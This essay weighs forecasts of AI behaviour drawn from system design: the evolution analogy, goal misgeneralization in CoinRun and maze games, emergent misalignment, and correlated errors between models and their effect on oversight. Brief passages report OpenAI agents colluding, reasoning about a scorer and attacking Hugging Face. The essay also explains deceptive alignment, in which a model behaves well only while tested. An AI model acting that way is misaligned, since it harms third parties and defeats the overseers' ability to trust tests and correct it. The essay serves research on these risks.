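*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument in detail. It defines an optimizer as anything that searches through possibilities for the ones that score best by some standard. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, is an optimizer whose standard is the reward or loss that the developers chose. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, for example if it compares plans before acting. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its standard the mesa-objective. Nobody writes down the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever behaves well on the training examples, so any mesa-objective that leads to good behaviour there can survive.

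Something can be made for a purpose without being an optimizer. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Plants are much the same, since they follow responses that evolution has already selected. People do search for ways to reach their goals when they make plans. To a first approximation, evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, including through relatives. People care about food, company, comfort and sex, which used to correlate with fitness, but few care about fitness itself.

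Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection would produce such substitutes, or proxies. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can avoid the injury without that calculation. In more complex surroundings, a ready-made proxy saves more work and more proxies are available, so Hubinger and colleagues suspect that complex training tasks favour proxies too.

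Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a stronger conclusion. They expect a powerful AI's goals to be as far from its training goal as human tastes are from what natural selection favoured, and just as hard to foresee. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that people now satisfy their taste for sugar with sweeteners that provide almost no energy. Someone who had watched early humans and knew exactly what selection favoured could hardly have predicted this. In 2022 Soares had also warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities would suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour would not.

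Their argument needs four premises:

1. Natural selection and AI training are alike in the ways that matter, since both keep changes that score better.
2. Selection favoured genetic fitness, but people pursue things that only correlated with it.
3. Fitness and these pursuits came apart once people had new abilities and new surroundings.
4. Advanced AI systems will have goals and gain new abilities in the same way, and nobody will correct the goals in time.

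Hubinger and colleagues make a weaker claim about the comparison. They call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny. One case is enough to show that selecting for one goal can produce a capable creature with different goals, but not to show how often that happens.

### Did selection train minds or ways of learning?

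Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the argument compares the wrong things. Selection shaped minds only indirectly, by adjusting genes that build a brain with certain drives and ways of learning. Each brain then learned for a lifetime. By Pope's estimate, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. When a person dies, everything the brain has learned is lost, except what other people have picked up. In AI training, by contrast, gradient descent directly adjusts the same parameters that later produce the system's behaviour.

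Pope also rejects the usual division between training and use, in which selection trained people in their ancestral surroundings and modern life then exposed the flaws in their goals. He argues that people alive today learned their values from modern experiences, so they and their ancestors are separate training runs on different data. In his view, differences in their behaviour therefore don't show how a finished system will act in new surroundings. He considers learning within a lifetime a much better guide to what AI training will produce.

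| | Natural selection | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What the process adjusts | Genes, which guide the growth of a brain | The network's own parameters |
| Information in each step | Which members of a generation left descendants | An error or reward signal that adjusts parameters throughout the network |
| Variety of environments | Whatever the ancestors happened to meet | Whatever the developers include |
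| What carries over | Genes and, in people, some culture | All the parameters, copied into the system that people use |

Hubinger and colleagues noted that evolution adjusts genes, which shape the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Evolution was therefore under pressure to find compact solutions, and an ability to plan towards a few goals is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Gradient descent lacks this particular pressure, though it may favour simple solutions for other reasons. So training may be less likely than evolution to produce a system with goals of its own.

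Natural selection also provides less information at each step than pretraining does. An organism's failure to leave descendants depends on its whole life and doesn't show which habit was responsible, whereas pretraining corrects the network at every token. Reinforcement learning falls between the two, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward. The comparison with selection should therefore fit such a model's reinforcement learning better than its pretraining.

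*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* accepts some of the differences but disputes Pope's conclusion. It argues that if people had turned out to work consciously towards genetic fitness, that would have been a reason to worry less about AI, so the fact that they don't must be a reason to worry more. The argument is correct, but the effect may be small. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that training usually produces the wrong goals and that it seldom does. They give the human outcome a probability of 90% if training usually goes wrong. If it seldom does, they still give it 60%, because selection had special handicaps. By Bayes' rule, their belief that training usually goes wrong should rise only from 50% to 60%. If the handicaps made the human outcome almost certain either way, as Pope believes, it should hardly rise at all.

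According to the response, the idea of separate training runs also offers little reassurance. If people's goals depend mainly on what they learn in a lifetime, an AI's goals will depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems.

Other critics deny that humans have failed by natural selection's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence greatly increased human genetic success, and that if intelligent creatures commonly lost interest in reproducing, we should find ruins left by earlier species that did. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because we know of only one species that became this intelligent, and it has had the contraceptive pill for less than a century. A comment on *The evolution argument sucks* points out that people today have far more children than chance would produce,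 but far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as failure depends on how closely we expect a creature to follow the goal that shaped it.

### Do trained systems seek their reward?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects to the assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. When a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The reward causes this change, but the robot need not know about the reward or want it. Similarly, someone who has grown fond of dogs through pleasant experiences usually wants the dogs themselves, and would turn down a drug that only reproduced the feeling.

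Turner's point partly supports the argument from evolution, since he agrees that selecting for something need not produce a system that seeks it. But it also means that a goal other than the reward isn't necessarily a failure. The robot's developers want it to care about tidying, and a robot that cared about the reward itself might try to seize the controls that deliver the reward. A forecaster who accepts this would study what the system is doing when it earns a reward, as well as the rule for awarding rewards.

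*When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a disagreement between Turner and the writer Gwern, who holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Turner's account fits best where training simply makes rewarded actions more likely. A program that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward comes closer to seeking reward by design. Language models complicate the question because they have already been trained on text about rewards and tests when reinforcement learning begins. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reasoned about how a scorer would judge them. Their goal may have been the score itself or only completing the task, and either could have led to the same behaviour.

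### Can developers correct what selection could not?

Natural selection couldn't look ahead, but developers can test a system on unusual inputs, examine its internal vectors, change the data and train it again. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution*, an online comment, says that selection typically needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable new trait in a mammal, and estimates that developers are 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, or more. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the evolution argument, one speaker says that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time, which on this view contradicts the idea that training for something can't produce it.

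*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that supervision has to be effective as well as present. Reproduction still limits human culture, since a religious movement whose members are celibate can't grow by having children. But the response argues that this check worked better when culture changed slowly, and that far more people now belong to cultures with very low birth rates. If AI systems begin to change faster than developers can check them, developers will lose their advantage in speed.

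Hubinger and colleagues describe a harder case, which they call deceptive alignment. A system that understood its training might behave well only as a means to some other goal, and stop when good behaviour no longer served that goal. Tests during training would then mislead researchers, who still can't reliably read a network's goals from its parameters. Early humans knew nothing about natural selection, so they couldn't have faked the behaviour it favoured, and their history is no evidence of how likely deceptive alignment is.

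### Do closer comparisons make better predictions?

*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) compares evolution and machine learning in more detail, though it doesn't focus on goals. It likens today's machine learning to the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that explains evolution by selection among inherited genetic variations. It describes training as a single round of selection, in which random starting parameters supply the variation and gradient descent strengthens the useful ones. Training a network on a new task can destroy what it learned before, whereas living things can keep adding to structures that already work. Some of their genes switch others on and off, so a small change can make an existing structure appear in a new place. For example, experimenters have made fruit flies grow eye-like structures on their wings.

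This systematic failure follows from the design, but researchers already knew about it, so the comparison explains an old result. In a longer paper, *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), Erden and Faltings present two learning systems based on biological development that they say overcome several limitations of current ones. That would support their design ideas, but it wouldn't test a forecast about the goals that ordinary training produces.

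In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning. I. Random networks* (2024), Frank reasons in the other direction, from machine learning to cells. Randomly connected networks can be surprisingly good at predicting their inputs, so he suggests that some biochemical circuits in cells began as random connections that selection later refined. He expects more of this randomness to remain in animals and plants than in bacteria, because selection works more precisely in large populations. In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning. II. Anomaly detection* (2024), he designs small circuits that a cell could use to detect unusual conditions. Frank says we lack a well-developed theory of where biological and artificial circuits must differ. These comparisons have produced hypotheses about cells and ideas for new learning systems, but apparently no experimentally confirmed forecast about a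 trained system's goals.

### Moving the coin

Researchers have tested the main claim of the evolution argument in simple video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. The reward was exactly what they intended, but an agent could earn it just as well by running to the end of the level as by looking for the coin.

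The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

To distinguish this from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. They write p_agt(τ) for the probability of the path averaged over agents with many possible goals, and p_dev(τ) for its probability averaged over devices that follow fixed rules without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average,

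p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They checked this definition in a small grid world. The method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it walked reliably to the place where its goal used to be, and about 7% when it wandered at random until it came across a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers had to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour.

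The success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with moved coins, and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. A developer who saw only the 59% could easily think that the agent had partly learned to look for coins.

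Langosco and colleagues reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, which made agents much better at going for it. In another version of the experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Agents in a maze needed more variety. Those that had always found cheese in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere, and agents continued to rely on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training. Nobody could have added contraceptives to the environment in which humans evolved, but developers can add this kind of variety to training if they know what to vary.

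### Which goal will the system learn?

Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a proxy that is correlated with the reward throughout training and is easier to learn than the intended goal. The proxy may be easier to learn because it depends on a simpler feature or because it occurs more often than the reward. This description is more useful to a forecaster than the human example alone, but several proxies can still fit it.

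In CoinRun, for instance, an agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end. The researchers tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, with no clear difference between when a coin was visible and when it wasn't. So two parts of the same system had learned different proxies for getting the coin.

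In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had imagined a very similar case, in which an agent trains in mazes where every door is red and later has to choose between blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. They named the two possible outcomes without saying which was more likely. Human evolution gives no reason to expect colour to matter more than shape here. To predict the agent's preference for colour, a forecaster would have to know what this kind of network learns most easily.

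The closest experimental parallel to the human appetite for sugar is a game with keys and chests, which Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent gets a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good policy. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The reward was correct, but the agent had still learned to treat a means as an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a related problem in rewards themselves, which often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it.

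People had proposed several of these tests before anyone ran them, so the results support the argument better than another account of human history would. But because the researchers designed the games to offer a proxy that would later fail, the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### From games to language models

Such a test is harder to run on a language model. Langosco and colleagues knew every reward their agent had received and could move one object without changing the rest of the game. A language model goes through several kinds of training, and its training text describes many goals it might imitate.

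One experiment from 2025 comes fairly close, although it used example answers instead of rewards. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to give users code with security flaws and not warn them. The model then sometimes gave harmful advice and expressed hostile views in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same, so the difference came from what the examples implied about why the model was writing it. Natural selection has no parallel, because genes don't spread differently according to the reason for a behaviour. A forecaster working from the evolution analogy would have had no reason to look at the users' requests.

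The cooperation among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may be an example outside the laboratory, if it was a habit left over from training, like running right in CoinRun. Researchers with access to the training could test this by changing it, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. They could train one model on tasks where helping other agents raises its score and another on tasks where it doesn't, then give both a task where helping lowers their own score.

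## Are failures systematic, and do differently built systems share them?

A language model produces partly random output, so it may help another agent in one run and ignore it in the next. Knowing how a model was designed can only help predict errors that recur. Researchers separate these from chance errors by splitting a model's error into bias, which comes from its average behaviour, and variance, which comes from differences between runs.

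Suppose two models each answer the same four-option question ten times. The right answer is A, and both models give it four times.

| | Answers in ten runs | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| Model 2 | A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 |

To calculate the split, we write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of a run is the sum of the squared differences between its answer and the right answer, which is 0 if the run is right and 2 if it is wrong. Model 1's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), and its squared bias is the error of that average, 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Its variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and the average answer, 0.48.

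The models are equally accurate, but their errors need different remedies. If a user runs each model many times and takes the most common answer, that answer will nearly always be A for Model 2 and B for Model 1.

A model can repeatedly fail on the same question without repeating the same wrong answer. When asked for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date each time. Much of that error would count as variance, but a forecaster could still have expected the model to get such a rare fact wrong.

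### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by acting inconsistently, which would appear as variance. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 40% for Model 1 and 60% for Model 2.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For the repairs, they compared which tests the code passed on each attempt.

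Variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. These tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts had a much higher share of variance than the shorter ones, though both groups were about equally accurate. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. Some questions may have a plausible short argument for only one answer but plausible long arguments for several, which would produce the same pattern in any model. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced the share of variance slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

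The effect of model size on the share of error due to variance depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share. On the hardest questions, the share tended to rise with size because bias fell faster than variance, but this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions, while Llama 3 models did not. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger transformers got closer to that point, but variance made up more of their remaining error.

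Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. In the online critique *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that their measure of incoherence would rate a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as almost completely incoherent, even though it hardly ever made a mistake. It would also rate a broken model as perfectly coherent if the model always gave the same answer. RobertM adds that in most of the experiments the share of error due to variance stayed the same or fell as models grew, and that a small model's bias may come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

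One of the paper's authors replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. Another author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, still expects such measurements to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

The paper supports a narrower forecast, that a model's errors on long tasks will be harder to reproduce than its errors on short ones. It provides little evidence about failures caused by a bad reward, because the researchers chose tasks whose objectives they considered well specified. They worry that a badly specified objective would make bias dominate. They also compared separate runs, so their results don't show how agents behave when they influence each other, as OpenAI's agents did before attacking Hugging Face.

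### Networks that fail on the same pictures

A bias can come from different parts of a system's design, and a forecaster can narrow down the cause by comparing systems that differ in only one part. If networks with different architectures but the same training data fail on the same inputs, the data are a likelier cause than the architecture.

Two accurate networks will agree on most inputs just because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measure error consistency, which is agreement beyond what the networks' accuracies imply. If the networks are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the inputs and err independently, the share on which both are right or both are wrong should be

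expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 0 when the networks agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs.

For example, suppose two classifiers each label 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both to be wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68%. If both are actually wrong on 12, then each is wrong alone on 8 and both are right on 72, so they agree on 84%. Error consistency is then (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

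Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that mixed one object's shape with another's texture, the networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. The pair with the highest error consistency (κ = 0.793) had very different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. A further network, CORnet-S, which its makers modelled on the primate brain, had an error consistency of 0.711 with an ordinary ResNet-50 on the mixed pictures, but only 0.066 with people.

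*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) directly compared the effects of data and architecture. Two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and the other on the restyled pictures used to reduce texture bias, agreed with each other less than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 that had both trained on ordinary ImageNet. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that any sufficiently flexible network will find the same shortcuts in the same data. Architecture mattered more when it was restrictive. A vision transformer's errors were more like those of a ResNet-50 than like those of a network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

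The test pictures can also make networks look alike. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) reports that many ImageNet pictures are either so easy that every network gets them right or so hard that every network gets them wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 pictures are easy and 10 are impossible, perhaps because their labels are wrong. On the other 20, each network has an independent 50% chance of being right. Two such networks are each about 80% accurate and are both right or both wrong on about 90 pictures. This gives a κ of about 0.69, even though their results are independent on the only 20 pictures where they can differ.

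A high κ is therefore weak evidence that the training data caused the errors, unless changing the data lowers κ. Changing only part of the data may not lower it. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), classifiers still made similar judgements even when the researchers trained them with different sets of labels or built them on different pretrained vision networks.

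### The same wrong answer from different companies

Two language models may choose the same wrong answer, which is a closer match than two networks merely being wrong on the same pictures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when both models are wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM.

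| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42.3% | 60% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict in every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Some agreement is natural because a tempting wrong answer may mislead any reader, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

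They then estimated how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared maker added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture about 8. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often. On HELM, a shared maker added only 2 points, while the same difference in accuracy added about 14. So the most accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies.

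These figures don't show that architecture causes shared errors. Many models on Hugging Face are adapted from other models, so two with the same architecture may also share their pretraining. The analysis had no measure of training data, which companies often keep secret. The features it included explained 34% of the variation in agreement on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

Shared errors can reveal undisclosed connections between models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already used correlated errors to group language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that instruction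 tuning strengthens the trend. This suggests that developers may be making their models more alike after pretraining as well.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models score how well 60 people's résumés fitted 30 jobs. In a simulation, 20 employers filling the same kind of job each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had picked interviewees at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the models' agreement in rejecting them may not all have been error.

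### Are models coming to represent the world alike?

Models may share errors because they increasingly organise information in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. The researchers propose that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

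Their evidence comes from neighbour overlap. For example, a researcher can take a captioned photograph and find the ten other photographs whose vectors in a vision model are closest to its vector, then find the ten other captions whose vectors in a language model are closest to its caption's vector. If four of those captions belong to four of those photographs, the overlap is 40%.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges how far this convergence goes. After correcting for similarity that could arise by chance, it found that the overlap between close neighbours still grew with model size, but similarity measured across whole sets of items at once mostly stopped growing. It therefore limits the claim to local neighbourhoods.

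Two papers from autumn 2026 dispute that limit. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that models also converge on a broad structure of relations between items, but that this convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier result partly to method, because applying the correction to the best match among many layers may have removed the growth. Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence at the global level remains an open question.

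Researchers also disagree about what models would be converging on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence itself overwhelming. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical similarity can't settle what a representation refers to, and so can't show that models share a picture of reality.

For a forecaster, the link between representations and errors matters more than the philosophical dispute, and it is less well tested. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations may explain the shared errors they found, but they didn't check whether the pairs of models with the most similar representations shared the most errors. Models with similar representations can still give different answers, because later training affects how they use them.

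### A second model as a check

Asking the same model again can reduce variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. A different model could catch the recurring errors, but only those it doesn't share.

Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and a person reviews every question on which they disagree. An error escapes only if both models give the same wrong answer. If each model has an error rate q, the definition of error consistency implies that both are wrong on a share of

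q² + κq(1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5% of the questions.

| Error consistency | Questions both get wrong | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 49 |

The top row assumes that the models also choose wrong answers at random. The other rows assume that when the models err together, they give the same answer 60% of the time, the average on HELM. The values of κ are illustrative because Kim and colleagues measured agreement differently. At κ = 0.5, ten times as many errors go undetected as the developer would expect from independent models. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem with separately written programs.

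Correlated errors would also make the check look more reassuring than it should. With independent errors, the models would agree on about 813 questions, and about 0.4% of the agreed answers would be wrong. With κ = 0.5, they would agree on 888, and 3.7% of those answers would be wrong.

Shared errors also cause trouble when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that, on both leaderboards, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right when it made the same mistakes. The overrating was often especially large for models from the grader's own company or family.

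A less similar checker can share fewer of the first model's errors, but it may also make more errors of its own. Suppose the second model gets 200 questions wrong instead of 100, and its error consistency with the first is only 0.2. It shares 46 of the first model's errors instead of 55. However, it is also wrong on 154 questions that the first model got right, compared with 45 before, so the person has many more disagreements to review. In the hiring simulation, employers found the best applicants when they used the latest model from each company, even though these models' judgements were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

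Developers can measure how often two models fail together by giving both the same set of questions with known answers and finding the share that both get wrong. They can then use that figure in place of the product of the models' error rates. The questions should resemble those the models will receive in use, because two models that fail separately on one kind of task may fail together on another.

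## Which predictions from design turned out wrong?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also assumed that errors were independent, in his case errors in the tokens of a single answer. This assumption led him to make a forecast in 2023 that was much too pessimistic.

PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes the argument from his slides. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

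P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong (e = 0.01), a 100-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer only 0.004% of the time. LeCun added that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

### When does one wrong token ruin an answer?

The arithmetic is correct, so the forecast's accuracy depends on its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. LeCun's slide explicitly stated only the independence assumption.

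The ability to recover from mistakes changes the result most. Suppose a model goes wrong on 1% of steps, then has a 10% chance at each step of detecting and fixing the mistake. In the long run, as many attempts go off track at each step as return to it. If q is the share on track, then 0.01q = 0.1(1 − q), so q settles at about 91%, however long the task is. This applies only to mistakes the model can undo, which excludes errors such as deleting the only copy of a file.

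A model can correct its own errors in a chain of thought. A comment on *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong estimate, then revise it and reach the right answer. The newer *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally describes how quality declines over long outputs, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an error.

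The error rate also varies between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are almost always right, the whole answer is right about 82% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on long tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers as words from the list came up one at a time. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Without a chain of thought, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

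LeCun assumed a constant error rate, which was too optimistic for the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. When the researchers inserted wrong totals earlier in a conversation, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text will add more errors to a record already full of them.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. In a single answer, GPT-5 could complete up to 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors had been independent and permanent, it could have made only about one error in every 10,000 steps to achieve that result.

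LeCun's formula can therefore support optimism as well. Under his assumptions, a model with accuracy p on each step completes tasks of ln 0.5 / ln p steps half the time. That length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain that hardly shows on a test of single steps lets the model complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

Adding numbers is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues warn that success on it does not guarantee success on real ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more realistic work, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the estimate doesn't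 show how far beyond that the model could go. The horizon isn't measured in tokens, so it can't be put into LeCun's formula, but an agent that could never repair an error would be unlikely to complete tasks this long.

METR's results for GPT-5 also show that much of its failure is systematic, and that task length alone is not enough to predict it. GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at random and at the same rate across tasks, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

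LeCun's forecast was wrong because the failure has diminished even though reasoning models still generate one token at a time, the feature he blamed. He could reply that training models to reason was the major redesign he had in mind, but that training left the feature in place.

### Can a network that learns "jump" also jump twice?

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They called this systematicity. A system that represents the first sentence with separate symbols for introducing and for each person can form the second by rearranging the same symbols. A neural network may represent each sentence in its own way, so nothing in its design guarantees that it can handle both.

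In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, to turn commands into actions. The training commands included "walk twice" and "run twice", but "jump" appeared only on its own. The networks nearly always failed on "jump twice", as one would have expected from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

Five years later, Lake and Baroni changed the training and reported in *Nature* that a transformer could be as systematic as people. The transformer practised on many small artificial languages, in which some invented words stood for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. Each question came with examples from one language, and the model had to translate a new combination of that language's words.

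In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the best version of that model on 100 new combinations. They kept the rules of the language and varied which word stood for which colour. The model translated 51 combinations correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and got 25 wrong under every assignment.

One of the model's failures came from changing a single colour in an instruction. In the test language, "A surround B" means A B A, "A thrice" means A A A, and "A after B" puts B's discs first. The model could translate "red surround red after red thrice", but it had trouble with "blue surround red after red thrice", which should give three red discs followed by blue, red, blue. It gave this answer 46% of the time, or an acceptable answer 70% of the time if we also allow another way of grouping the words. Accuracy also depended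 on which colour the examples had shown only in isolation, ranging from 16% for yellow to 62% for green.

The model also failed outside its training range of two to eight discs per operation. It couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times or to leave it as a single disc, even when it only had to copy the answer from the examples. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new models without any operations that produced four discs, those models could not reliably produce four.

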